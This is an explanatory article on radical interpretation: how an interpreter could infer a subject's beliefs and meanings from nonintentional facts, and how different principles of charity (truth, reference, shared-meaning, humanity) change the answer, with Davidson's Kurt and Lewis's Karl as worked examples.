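# Radical interpretation: working out beliefs from nonintentional facts, and how the principle of charity changes the answer

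## The problem, the permitted evidence and the kinds of charity

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a subject believes, wants and means, using only facts that can be stated without mentioning beliefs, wants or meanings. The philosopher Donald Davidson named the task in a 1973 article, and David Lewis restated it in a reply the following year. Both built on W. V. O. Quine's earlier problem of translating a wholly unknown language. Philosophers use the task mainly to ask what makes it true that someone has one belief rather than another, and nobody expects to carry it out in full.

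Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a claim that can be true or false. The content of such a state is how the world must be for the belief to be true or the desire satisfied. Different attitudes can have the same content. In an example from Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, a patient can both believe that they will get well and want to get well. An interpretation therefore has to supply both the attitude and the content, and sometimes a number as well. Credence is degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Utility is strength of desire. It is harder to assign than credence because, as Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, desire has no obvious absolute scale. Desire may only be a matter of which of two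 things a person prefers.

### What the interpreter may use

We usually find out what people believe by asking them. A radical interpreter cannot rely on this, because understanding an answer requires knowing what the words mean, and meanings are among the things the interpreter is trying to find out. A visitor to Budapest who knows no Hungarian learns nothing about the weather from hearing "Esik az eső" ("It's raining"). The evidence also cannot include descriptions of behaviour that attribute a belief or an intention. For example, it can include the fact that a woman's arm went up and moved from side to side when her friend came round the corner, but not that she waved to him. Permitted facts of this sort are called nonintentional because they are not about what anything means, represents, believes or wants.

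Philosophers disagree about how many of these facts to allow. Quine and Davidson allowed only behaviour in observable circumstances. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine did so because he held that the physical facts must settle any question that has an answer, and that the relevant physical facts about language are what speakers are disposed to do in public. Lewis allowed every physical fact about the subject, including facts about the brain. Chalmers adds computational facts (the algorithm a system runs and the states it passes through) and relevant facts about the system's surroundings. Lewis admitted that his version was not a real-life task, since nobody has that kind of knowledge of a brain. Chalmers replies that people can come close to having such knowledge of an artificial neural network.

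Two subjects might behave alike in every possible circumstance but have brains that work quite differently. An interpreter limited to the evidence Quine permits must treat them the same, whereas one with the evidence Lewis permits need not. Even with this extra evidence, the interpreter needs a rule for inferring beliefs from physical facts, because a complete physical description of a brain doesn't state that its owner believes it is raining.

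### One remark, two unknowns

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, gives an everyday case that shows why the rule is hard to find. A man walking down a city street feels drops on his head and says "It's raining", but the drops are condensation from an air conditioner. He may mean by "rain" what everybody means and have a false belief about where the water came from, or he may use "rain" for any water that falls on people in the street and have a true belief. The sounds, the drops and the man's movements are the same either way. An interpreter could work out the meaning from the belief, or the belief from the meaning, but can't get either from the remark alone.

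More evidence can help without settling what the man means. Suppose he looks up, sees the machine and says "Oh, it isn't raining after all". This favours the ordinary meaning of "rain", but an interpreter could still take the word to mean water falling from no visible source, which would make both remarks true. Each reinterpretation of this kind makes it harder to make sense of what he says about other things, such as clouds, gutters and the forecast, so someone has to decide how to weigh these difficulties.

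Quine's 1960 case also removes the shared language. A translator meets a speaker whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by pointing to other rabbits, and to an owl, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether the speaker assents or dissents. Her guess passes every test, but so would "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an ear or a leg still attached to it. "Lo, a time-slice of a rabbit", meaning a momentary stage in the animal's life, would pass too. Pointing can't distinguish these translations, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The translation is therefore underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits more than one. Quine drew the stronger conclusion that it is indeterminate,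 meaning that no fact beyond the evidence makes one of the translations right.

In practice, nobody thinks their neighbours are talking about undetached rabbit parts. Interpreters add to the evidence an assumption about what people are likely to think and say, which philosophers call a principle of charity.

### Charles and Caesar

N. L. Wilson named the principle in 1959 and wanted it for the narrow task of settling whom a proper name stands for. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, works through the example. Charles makes five statements containing the name "Caesar". The interpreter understands every other word in them but knows no Roman history. For each individual in the universe, the interpreter counts how many of the five statements would be true if "Caesar" stood for that individual, though only two candidates matter.

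| Charles's statement | If "Caesar" stands for Julius Caesar | If "Caesar" stands for Boudica's husband |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul | true | false |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon | true | false |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March | true | false |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) | true | false |
| Caesar was married to Boudica | false | true |
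| Statements that come out true | 4 | 1 |

A legionary who crossed the Rubicon in Caesar's army would make one of Charles's five statements true, or two if he also shared Caesar's grammatical habits. Julius Caesar makes four true, more than any other candidate, so Charles's "Caesar" refers to him. The fifth statement is then false, and Charles is mistaken that Caesar married a British queen, who in fact led her revolt about a century after Caesar's death. The principle therefore allows Charles some false beliefs, but only as few as the candidates permit.

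Wilson's interpreter must already understand phrases such as "conquered Gaul" before she can count how many of the speaker's statements are true. Jackman extends the principle to a subject whose words the interpreter does not yet understand by applying it to the whole language at once. The interpreter looks for the assignment of meanings to all the words together that makes the subject's commitments true as far as possible. These commitments cannot be literally counted, because they include what the subject takes for granted and everything that follows from it. Someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end.

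Jackman's remedy is to weigh commitments instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the subject would keep the first and drop the second on learning that one of them was false. This can change the verdict on Charles. If he cared about nothing in ancient history except Boudica, and would give up his beliefs about Gaul, the Rubicon and the rest before his belief about the marriage, the weights might favour her husband despite the score.

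Siantonas raises a different worry. On Wilson's account, Charles could have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, four true and four false, and since forgotten three of the false ones. He would then get four out of five right only because of what he happened to forget. Wilson's principle doesn't rule this out, because it depends only on how many of the statements are true, not on how Charles came by them.

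### What to hold fixed

Wilson's rule, which is to choose the interpretation on which most of the subject's beliefs are true, is a form of truth charity. An interpreter who uses reference charity instead first settles what the subject's words or concepts stand for, often by tracing them to their origins, and accepts whatever false beliefs result. An argument by Saul Kripke, which Jackman reports, motivates this approach. Suppose that everything people believe about the logician Kurt Gödel is false of him and true of somebody else. They still seem to be talking about Gödel when they use the name "Gödel", and to be wrong about him.

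With shared-meaning charity, the interpreter assumes that the subject has the ordinary public concepts and treats any difference from other people as a difference in belief. The man under the air conditioner then has the ordinary concept of rain and a false belief about some drops. The standard argument for interpreting people this way is Tyler Burge's, about a patient who misapplies the word "arthritis".

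A change to Wilson's story shows how these principles differ. Suppose a friend once told Charles about Boudica's husband and jokingly called him "Caesar". Charles later overheard four remarks about the Roman general and took them to be about the same man. An interpreter who counts true beliefs still concludes that Charles means Julius Caesar, because that makes four of his five beliefs true. If she traces the name back to the friend's joke, she concludes that he means Boudica's husband, which makes only one of the five true. If she takes Charles to be using the name as the public does, she again concludes that he means Julius Caesar, but regardless of how many of his beliefs that makes true.

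"Truth charity", "reference charity" and "shared-meaning charity" are convenient labels rather than established terms, and authors classify the kinds of charity differently. Ludwig explains that Davidson came to distinguish a principle of Coherence from a principle of Correspondence. Coherence requires an interpreter to find the subject largely rational in belief and action, while Correspondence concerns truth. Lewis's constraints on interpretation include rationalisation, which requires that the attributed beliefs and desires give good reasons for what the subject does.

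Jackman thinks that Davidson conflated truth and rationality, which weakened his treatment of both. A rationality requirement helps an interpreter decide which sentences someone accepts, whereas Wilson's principle takes the accepted sentences as given and assigns meanings to them. Jackman also denies that cases like Kripke's refute truth charity once it is weighted and applied to the whole language. The defence might be that most speakers are also committed to the claim that "Gödel" names the man other people call by that name, and would sooner give up many of their beliefs about the history of logic than that claim.

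### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), proposed that interpreters should not aim to maximise truth. In his best-known example, which Siantonas retells, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter trying to make the remark true should take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. That is plainly wrong, because Paul has mistaken the man in front of him for a philosopher. A chance resemblance or a misread cue could easily explain that mistake, whereas nothing in Paul's situation would explain his having a true belief about a stranger he cannot see.

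Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter attributes the attitudes that would be reasonable in the subject's position, or that the interpreter would naturally have there. Anyone in Paul's position might have formed a false belief about the man in view, but would have formed no belief about the man in the garden because, as Grandy put it, Paul has no causal connection with him.

It is unclear how much the example damages truth charity. It works against an interpreter who considers one remark in isolation. But Paul would presumably also say that the man with the martini is standing in front of him, and perhaps that the man is tall and needs a haircut. These claims are true of the man in view and not of the one in the garden. Jackman's version of charity, which applies to all of Paul's commitments together, can therefore also identify the right man. Grandy's principle does so more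 directly and explains Paul's mistake.

It also suits Grandy's view that the purpose of interpretation is to predict what people will do. Siantonas imagines a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We can guess that he will dance. If a translator instead credited him with a desire to dance with an abacus and a belief that this would halve Leeds United's shots on goal, no one could say what he would do next, and the translation would be useless however many of his sentences it made true.

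Looking for reasonable attitudes and looking for natural ones can lead to different interpretations. Ludwig describes an experiment in which psychologists lay out four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one face and a number on the other. People have to test the rule that a vowel always has an odd number behind it, turning over as few cards as they can. The answer is E and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but many students turn over E and 5. An interpreter looking for reasonable attitudes will wonder whether the students took the rule to run both ways, so that an odd number also requires a vowel. That would give them a reason to turn over the 5. An interpreter content with natural attitudes can assume that they understood the rule as written and made an ordinary human mistake. The first interpretation does not explain why they left the 4, since students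 who took the rule both ways would still need to check it. Ludwig puts that omission down partly to inattention, so his explanation still relies on an ordinary human lapse.

### Same inside, different outside

Internal duplicates, two subjects with the same internal physical state but possibly different surroundings or histories, are a sharp test for all these principles. Suppose Paul has a duplicate at a party in another city, facing a different man who looks just the same but really is a philosopher. The two Pauls have the same brain states and make the same sounds. Yet if each is talking about the man in front of him, their beliefs are about different people, and Paul's is false while his duplicate's is true. Content that can differ with surroundings in this way is called wide content. Narrow content is the same in internal duplicates, and here it may be only that there is a philosopher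 with a martini in view.

An interpreter whose principle uses only internal facts must give both Pauls the same beliefs, because those facts are the same for both. If her principle also uses facts about their surroundings, she may give them different beliefs. Truth charity uses such facts, since what is true depends on how things are outside the head. Reference charity uses the history of a word, and shared-meaning charity uses the habits of a community. Under the principle of humanity, the result depends on what counts as the subject's position. The two Pauls can differ in their beliefs if that position includes the actual man standing there, but not if it includes only how things look to them. The most famous pair of this kind comes from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where two people with identical brains live around different liquids.

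### A working rule, or part of what belief is

Quine first offered charity as practical advice. If a translator finds a whole people asserting obvious absurdities, she should suspect her dictionary, because a bad translation is more likely than a whole people being that silly. Jackman classes this as a rule of thumb and notes that Quine went further ten years later, holding that translators must build in agreement on obvious truths because they have no better evidence.

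Wilson meant something stronger. He was asking how words come to be connected with things, and he did not intend anyone to actually search through every individual in the universe. On his view, the name stands for Julius Caesar because Julius Caesar makes most of Charles's statements true. Lewis, too, was asking not mainly how anyone could find out the attitudes of his imagined subject, Karl, but "how do the facts determine these facts?" Interpretivism generalizes this view, holding that to have a belief just is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Charity is then part of what belief is. Davidson treated charity both as a way to find out beliefs and as part of what belief is, arguing that nothing counts as a believer unless an interpreter can find it largely right.

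The two views differ over people whom nobody could interpret. Colin McGinn, another writer in this tradition whom Siantonas discusses, holds that an interpreter must assume that her subjects generally trust their own experience. But he allows that someone who systematically distrusted it could exist, with beliefs that no interpreter could discover. An interpretivist must deny that such a person could exist.

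The two kinds of charity also differ in whether they allow exceptions. People constantly, and rightly, credit one another with false and even inconsistent beliefs. A working rule can have many such exceptions and still be useful. But Jackman accepts that if a principle is supposed to fix what words mean, a single case in which it gives the wrong meaning is a counterexample. This is why so much of the argument about charity concerns odd individual cases.

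The two kinds of charity also give different results when there is a tie. Suppose Charles had remembered all eight of his sentences, and the four that are false of Julius Caesar were all true of Boudica's husband, so that four were true of each man. If charity is only a method, Charles means one of the two men, but the interpreter cannot tell which. If charity fixes what he means, there is nothing more for her to find out, and it is indeterminate whom Charles was talking about.

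## Kurt: a speaker of an unknown language

Davidson's 1973 article begins with a man called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". Any German speaker knows that Kurt has said it is raining. Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson* that Davidson asked what an interpreter could know that would enable her to understand Kurt, and how she could learn it if she started with no German. Quine's translator wanted a manual pairing a stranger's sentences with sentences of another language. Davidson thought this was not enough, because someone could have a perfect German–Hungarian manual and understand neither language. Davidson's interpreter has to state the circumstances in which Kurt's sentences are true.

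### T-sentences

She records her findings in this form:

"Es regnet" is true when spoken by x at t if and only if it is raining near x at t.

The German words on the left are quoted, and the English words on the right are used to describe the weather. She needs the speaker x and the time t because the same words can be true in Hamburg at noon and false in Munich an hour later. Philosophers call these T-sentences, after a requirement that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. Tarski assumed that the right-hand side translates the left, and used this to define truth for formal languages. Davidson instead took truth as already understood and tried to derive translation from it.

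Kurt learned German in a finite time and can understand sentences he has never heard. The interpreter therefore needs a finite set of rules that yields a T-sentence for each of infinitely many sentences. Suppose she has T-sentences for "Es regnet" and "Es schneit" ("It's snowing"). She also has two rules. Adding "nicht" to either sentence gives one that is true exactly when the original is not, and joining two sentences with "und" gives one that is true exactly when both are. She can then work out that "Es schneit und es regnet nicht" is true when spoken by x at t if and only if it is snowing near x at t and not raining near x at t.

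A T-sentence can be true without giving the meaning of the sentence it describes. "If and only if" requires only that the two sides are both true or both false, so "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true. Davidson's first answer was that the rules that produce the T-sentence must also give the right results for "Das ist Schnee" ("That is snow") and "Das ist weiss" ("That is white"), whatever the speaker is pointing at. Rules that confuse white with green give the wrong result for "Das ist weiss" when the speaker points at snow.

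Ludwig describes a way round this that John Foster and Brian Loar found in 1976. They add something that is always true to a correct rule, so that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining near x at t and 2 + 2 = 4. The new rule is never wrong about when Kurt's sentence is true, but Kurt was not talking about arithmetic. Requiring the T-sentences to hold also for things Kurt might have said but didn't does not help, since 2 + 2 would still have been 4. In response, Davidson looked for a further constraint on the T-sentences in how the interpreter arrives at them.

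### Holding a sentence true

The interpreter starts from facts about which sentences Kurt holds true, and when. To hold a sentence true is to believe that it is true, so Davidson's evidence already seems to include beliefs. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, grant that holding-true is already a semantic attitude. Davidson replies that the interpreter can know that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true without knowing what it means or which belief about the world leads him to hold it true. Similarly, a juror can often tell that a foreign witness stands by a statement before anyone has translated it.

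Still, facts about holding-true are not strictly nonintentional. Davidson called them an intermediate stage, and assumed that the interpreter could reach them from plainer facts about behaviour. Ludwig stresses how little evidence she has at that point. She can't reason that Kurt is human like her and so means it when he nods as she would, because interpretation would then really rest on her knowledge of her own mind. Kurt might be joking, lying or rehearsing a play. We usually tell these apart by knowing something about what a person wants, which the interpreter doesn't yet know. In 1973 Davidson said little about how she would solve this problem. He later used decision theory, and started instead from which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true.

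### Eight utterances

Suppose the interpreter gets past this difficulty and collects eight sentences that Kurt holds true over one winter and spring. The last two columns show whether each sentence is true under each of two translations she is considering.

| | What is happening near Kurt | Sentence he holds true | If "regnet" is about rain | If "regnet" is about any falling water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
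| 1 | Rain; he is in the street | Es regnet | true | true |
| 2 | Clear sky; he is in the street | Es regnet nicht | true | true |
| 3 | Rain; he is at a bus stop | Es regnet | true | true |
| 4 | Snow; he is in the street | Es schneit | true | true |
| 5 | Clear sky; he is spraying his garden with a hose | Es regnet nicht | true | false |
| 6 | Rain; he is looking out of a window | Es regnet | true | true |
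| 7 | Clear sky; a sprinkler he cannot see is wetting his window | Es regnet | false | true |
| 8 | Snow; he is in the garden | Es schneit und es regnet nicht | true | true |

According to *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, a commentary on the Philosophy Forum website, Davidson's interpreter looks first for logical structure. Kurt never holds "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" true together, which suggests that "nicht" is a negation. If she tests combined sentences on him and he accepts one with "und" only when he accepts both halves, she can take "und" to mean "and".

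She next takes sentences that Kurt accepts at some times and not at others, and looks for what changes around him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* breaks this into three steps. First, she observes that Kurt belongs to a community of German speakers, that he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and that it is raining near him then. Second, after more observations, she generalises that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining near them. Third, she takes this to support the T-sentence, which states when "Es regnet" is true rather than when people think it is. For the third step, she has to assume that people are mostly right about the weather around them.

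The seventh utterance doesn't fit the generalisation, but she can't call it a mistake until she has a translation. On the second translation it is true, and Kurt was mistaken about the garden hose instead. Each translation makes seven of the eight utterances true, so she can't choose between them by counting. But Kurt could easily mistake drops on a window for rain when the sprinkler was out of sight, and he could hardly miss the water coming out of his own hose. She concludes that "regnet" is about rain and that Kurt's one mistake was the seventh utterance.

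Davidson gave a similar case in 1974, with a speaker of the interpreter's own language. A ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you.

The remaining sentences are those Kurt accepts in any weather, such as "Schnee ist weiss", and those about things far away or long ago. The interpreter works these out from words she has met in other sentences. The less a sentence has to do with what is in front of Kurt, the more easily she can attribute to him a belief she thinks is false. If he holds true a sentence that seems to mean that rain is a punishment from God, she doesn't need to look for a meaning that would make it true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*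 describes it, she then keeps adjusting the meanings and beliefs in light of each other until they stop changing.

### Why charity is not optional

Davidson compared holding a sentence true to a vector of two forces, the sentence's meaning and the speaker's belief. If the interpreter assumes nothing about Kurt's beliefs, "Es regnet" could mean that it is not raining, with Kurt wrong about the weather almost every time. It could also mean that Napoleon was tall, if Kurt starts believing this whenever it rains and stops whenever the sky clears. She can make any meaning fit all eight utterances by inventing suitable beliefs, so nothing Kurt says could count against a translation. Davidson wrote in 1974 that "charity is forced on us", by which he meant that without it there is no evidence about meaning.

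Davidson later divided charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence, and the interpreter used both with Kurt. She relied on coherence, the assumption that Kurt reasons more or less logically, to find "nicht" and "und". She got from rain to "Es regnet" by relying on correspondence, the assumption that he responds to the same features of the world that she would in his place and that his simplest beliefs are about the things that cause them. She can withdraw any one belief she has attributed to Kurt, as she did with the seventh utterance, but Davidson held that she can't give up the two principles and still be interpreting him.

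The argument shows that the interpreter must assume something about Kurt's beliefs, but it is less clear that she must assume they are mostly true. Grandy's principle of humanity would also exclude the translation about Napoleon, since nobody would change their mind about his height every time it rained. It also explains the sprinkler case better, and Ludwig notes that the principle of correspondence itself moves towards Grandy's principle. Moreover, what an interpreter must assume about Kurt may not be true of him. Davidson ruled out this possibility by treating charity as part of what belief is, and inferred that nobody could be massively mistaken about the world.

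### Beliefs that cannot be counted

In 1973 Davidson wanted a theory that made Kurt right as often as possible. The obvious objection is that nobody can count commitments, which led Jackman to weigh them instead. Davidson saw this problem himself, and added in the same article that he did not mean "maximise" literally and that the interpreter should allow for mistakes she can understand.

Counting true sentences can mislead even where it is possible. If "Es regnet" means that it is raining or that a sprinkler is wetting a window, all eight of Kurt's sentences are true, one more than if it means just that it is raining. An interpreter who relied on counting alone would have to prefer the sprinkler translation, although its only advantage is that it turns an ordinary mistake into a truth.

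By 1984, in the introduction to his collected essays on the subject, Davidson was saying that interpretation needs "the right sort of agreement". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls his talk of maximising agreement misleading, because the interpreter should attribute a false belief whenever what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable. Agreement about the weather, for example, matters most when Kurt can observe it directly. This answers the complaint about counting, but Davidson admitted that the right sort of agreement is no easier to define than a good reason for a belief. Wilson's interpreter could settle whom Charles meant by counting, whereas Davidson's has to judge what it makes sense for Kurt to think, and two careful interpreters might judge differently.

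### Stich on what Davidson delivered

Stich (1976), in *Davidson's Semantic Program*, took Davidson to be abandoning meaning and studying truth conditions instead, much as doctors stopped talking about possession by the devil and began talking about nervous disorders. Ludwig thinks this is a misreading. If Davidson had wanted only true T-sentences, the T-sentence containing 2 + 2 = 4 would not have troubled him, and he would have had no reason to look for a further constraint.

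Stich's other criticism is harder to answer. Davidson had promised T-sentences for ordinary sentences such as "Shem kicked Shaun", but he supplied a theory for logical paraphrases of them, such as "There was an event that was a kicking of Shaun by Shem". Somebody has to choose the paraphrase, and Stich could see no empirical way to tell a right choice from a wrong one. To show this, he invented a predicate, "Wahr", and paraphrased every English sentence as "Wahr" followed by that sentence in quotation marks. He stipulated that the paraphrase is true whenever the original is. The resulting theory needs only two axioms, and he argued that it passes Davidson's test as well as Davidson's own theory does.

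A theory built from Stich's paraphrases would be no use for interpreting Kurt. An interpreter who knows only that "Es regnet" is true if and only if "Wahr" applies to "Es regnet" has not connected the sentence to the weather, and none of the eight observations bears on what she has written. Davidson's paraphrases also explain why certain inferences are valid. For example, if Sebastian strolled through Bologna at 2 a.m., then he strolled through Bologna. On Davidson's analysis, the first sentence means that there was an event that was a stroll by Sebastian, was through Bologna and was at 2 a.m., and the second leaves out the last part. Stich's paraphrases don't have separate parts like these, so they can't explain the inference. However, two different paraphrases might license all the same inferences, and the interpreter would then have no evidence for choosing between them.

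### Fodor and Lepore on whether it can be done

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked in a 1994 paper whether radical interpretation is possible. Field linguists learn unknown languages and children learn their first, but this doesn't show that Davidson's interpreter could learn one. Linguists start out knowing a good deal about human beings and their languages, and children may be born with some such knowledge, while Davidson's interpreter isn't allowed to use any.

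Davidson replied the same year in "Radical Interpretation Interpreted". He described his account as an informal proof that the evidence he allows, together with constraints on how beliefs, values and language fit together, is enough to understand a speaker. He accepted that linguists may use other evidence, and he had not argued that interpretation must be possible because they succeed at it. So his account doesn't depend on how anybody actually learns German. Lepore, writing with Ludwig, later argued that the evidence Davidson allows isn't enough. Rawling agrees with them and adds an argument of his own.

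One reason for doubt is that Kurt's use of "Es regnet" is correlated with many things besides rain. Whenever it rains near him, drops are falling and there is a cloud above them. Ludwig points out that such correlations also hold only under certain background conditions, since people do not hold "There is a rabbit" true every time a rabbit is nearby. An interpreter could take the sentence to be about part of that background, treat the rabbit as a background condition instead, and make a similar switch for every other sentence. She might end up with a very different theory that fits the evidence equally well.

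Fodor returned to the subject in a review of Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* in the London Review of Books. He asked why the facts about meaning should be guaranteed to lie within reach of interpreters, when nobody thinks that the facts about how the universe began must lie within reach of astronomers. Those facts may be too far away or too long ago. A Davidsonian can answer that words, unlike stars, are for communicating, and that a meaning no listener could discover would be no use to Kurt in talking to anyone. Fodor accepts that a language used for communication plausibly has to be interpretable. But he thinks there could be a language used only for reasoning, such as the innate "language of thought" in which some cognitive scientists believe we think, and he sees no reason why an outsider should be able to learn it.

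The answer about communication is good for spoken German, but it doesn't establish everything Davidson wanted. German speakers must be able to understand one another somehow, but they could do so partly by relying on their similarity to one another, which Davidson's interpreter isn't allowed to do.

Fodor also doubted that much would follow if every language were interpretable. In his example, Paul says "mouse" mostly when there seem to be mice around, and Peter interprets him as talking about mice, but both are usually looking at balls of dust under the furniture. Peter finds Paul right nearly every time because Peter makes the same mistake. By using charity, Peter interprets Paul as agreeing with him, but their agreement isn't enough to show that what they agree on is true.

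### Changing what every word refers to

Even if the interpreter has correctly identified every sentence Kurt holds true, and every circumstance in which each would be true, she might still be unable to say what his words refer to. Logicians show this with a permutation, a rule that matches each thing with exactly one thing and leaves nothing out.

In a simple example, Kurt knows three people, Anna, Bruno and Cora, and only Anna is asleep. On the standard scheme, each name stands for its bearer, and "schläft" ("is asleep") is true of anyone asleep. The shifted scheme uses a ring in which Bruno comes after Anna, Cora after Bruno, and Anna after Cora. Each name stands for the person just after its bearer, and "schläft" is true of anyone who comes just after a sleeper.

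| Kurt's sentence | Standard scheme | Shifted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Anna schläft | Anna is asleep: true | Bruno comes just after a sleeper: true |
| Bruno schläft | Bruno is asleep: false | Cora comes just after a sleeper: false |
| Cora schläft | Cora is asleep: false | Anna comes just after a sleeper: false |

The trick works for any permutation f. If a name stood for an object o, it now stands for f(o). If a predicate was true of the things that are F, it is now true of the things f matches with them. Under this new scheme, a sentence that applies the predicate to the name is true if and only if f matches something that is F with f(o). Since f never matches two things with the same thing, that something can only be o, so the sentence is true exactly when o is F, as before. Predicates such as "loves" change in the same way, one pair at a time. "Not" and "and" need no change, since they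 depend only on whether the sentences they apply to are true. If Anna wakes up and Bruno dozes off, the truth values change in the same way on both schemes, so watching Kurt for longer won't help us choose between them.

Asking him won't help either. Quine considered a translator who points to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" would seem to mean the whole rabbit, because an ear is not a foot. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The speaker could then say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, because the ear and the foot belong to the same rabbit.

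Davidson accepted the conclusion. He thought that the evidence bears on whole sentences, and that an interpreter assigns references to words only to derive T-sentences. He compared the rival schemes to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature without either being wrong. Ludwig objects to rival interpretations in general because they don't look like this to the interpreter. She has to state them in her own language, where they are about different things, such as Anna and Bruno, rather than the same thing measured on two scales.

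An interpreter who uses reference charity can reject the shifted scheme by tracing Kurt's use of "Anna" back through the people he learned it from to the naming of a particular baby, who was not Bruno. To do this, she needs to know the history of the name as well as the circumstances in which Kurt's sentences are true. She also needs a reason to think that this history settles what the name refers to, and Davidson would say that nothing in Kurt's use of whole sentences gives her one.

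## Karl: a man known only as a physical system

Davidson's interpreter begins with sentences that Kurt holds true, so she already knows a little about his mind. In Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and no others. She knows the mass and charge of every particle in his body, every movement he makes, the light and sound that reach him, and his whole physical history. She also knows how these facts depend on one another, and therefore what his body would have done if different light had reached his eyes.

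Lewis called this body of facts P. From P the interpreter has to work out three things:

- Ao: Karl's beliefs and desires, with their strengths, stated in our language
- Ak: the same beliefs and desires, stated in Karl's language
- M: what Karl's sentences mean, and chiefly when they are true

In Lewis's examples, Karl speaks Pig Latin. Ao might include his belief that snow is white, and Ak might include his belief in whatever "ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses. The interpreter could know either of these without the other until she has M.

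Lewis assumed that P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, determines what Karl believes, wants and means, as far as anything does. Two Karls who were physically identical, including their histories, could therefore not differ in any of these. If P leaves a question about Karl's beliefs open, the question has no definite answer.

### Six constraints

The interpreter gets from P to the rest by relying on what everybody knows about how a person's beliefs and desires normally relate to what that person senses, does and says. Lewis arranged these commonplaces into six principles, and admitted that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others.

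| Principle | What an interpretation of Karl has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has had |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | Given the meanings in M, he tries to speak the truth and expects the people he talks to to do the same |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all his sentences |
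| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he strongly believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | He has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis hoped to put Rationalisation in numerical terms. The interpreter lists the things Karl could do at a given moment. The one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely Karl thinks each one is. The interpreter must describe what Karl does as raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along certain paths, and not as signing a cheque.

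### Attitudes before language

Lewis sketched how Davidson's approach would use this evidence. The interpreter first uses Charity to attribute provisional beliefs to Karl, which help her spot occasions when he might have a reason to lie. She next works out his beliefs and meanings together, as with Kurt, and then uses his behaviour to find out what he wants. If the result changes her view of when he was sincere, she repeats the process.

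Lewis preferred to complete Ao before interpreting Karl's language. Using Rationalisation and Charity, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make sense of everything Karl's body does, including the sounds it makes. She then uses Truthfulness to find M. Suppose that, according to Ao, Karl wants to utter "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, believes that other people have the same desire, and tends to believe that a lion is present when he hears the word. Together with some further expectations of this kind, these attitudes amount to a convention, and "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. She then fills in Ak from Ao and M by the Triangle principle.

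Lewis complained that Davidson's method wastes evidence. If Karl climbs a tree whenever a lion appears, he reveals a belief about lions without saying anything, but Davidson's interpreter uses such behaviour only to work out his desires. The method also treats speech mainly as a display of belief and neglects the expectations that speakers have of one another. An interpreter who ignores this evidence may find several combinations of belief and meaning equally good when the omitted evidence would show which is better. Davidson's later use of preferences partly meets this complaint because it includes desires from the start.

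Lewis's order also faces a difficulty. *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (Pautz 2021) argues that a Karl without language could have beliefs about the things around him but not about quantum mechanics or exact large numbers. He could not believe, for instance, that there are exactly 167 things behind him. Suppose that Karl does have a language and lectures on quantum mechanics. To explain why he makes those sounds, the interpreter probably has to attribute beliefs about what his audience will take them to mean, so she needs part of M before she has finished Ao. Lewis's fallback for such cases was to try out complete solutions for Ao, Ak and M together. He thought having to use it "would be no great defeat", since he was not looking for a practical method.

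### The slow clocks

In its crude form, Lewis's Charity gives Karl our own beliefs and desires as far as the other principles allow. Lewis improved on this because Karl's life may have given him good reasons to be wrong. The improved version has two parts:

- There is one inductive method, or way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead to approximately our beliefs from our lifetime's evidence and to approximately Karl's beliefs from his.
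- There is one system of basic values, or things wanted for their own sake, that would yield approximately our desires given our beliefs and approximately Karl's desires given his.

The word "approximately" allows for differences in upbringing. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, for example, or he may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis knew that the principle of charity makes our opinions the standard for Karl's, and he defended this by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

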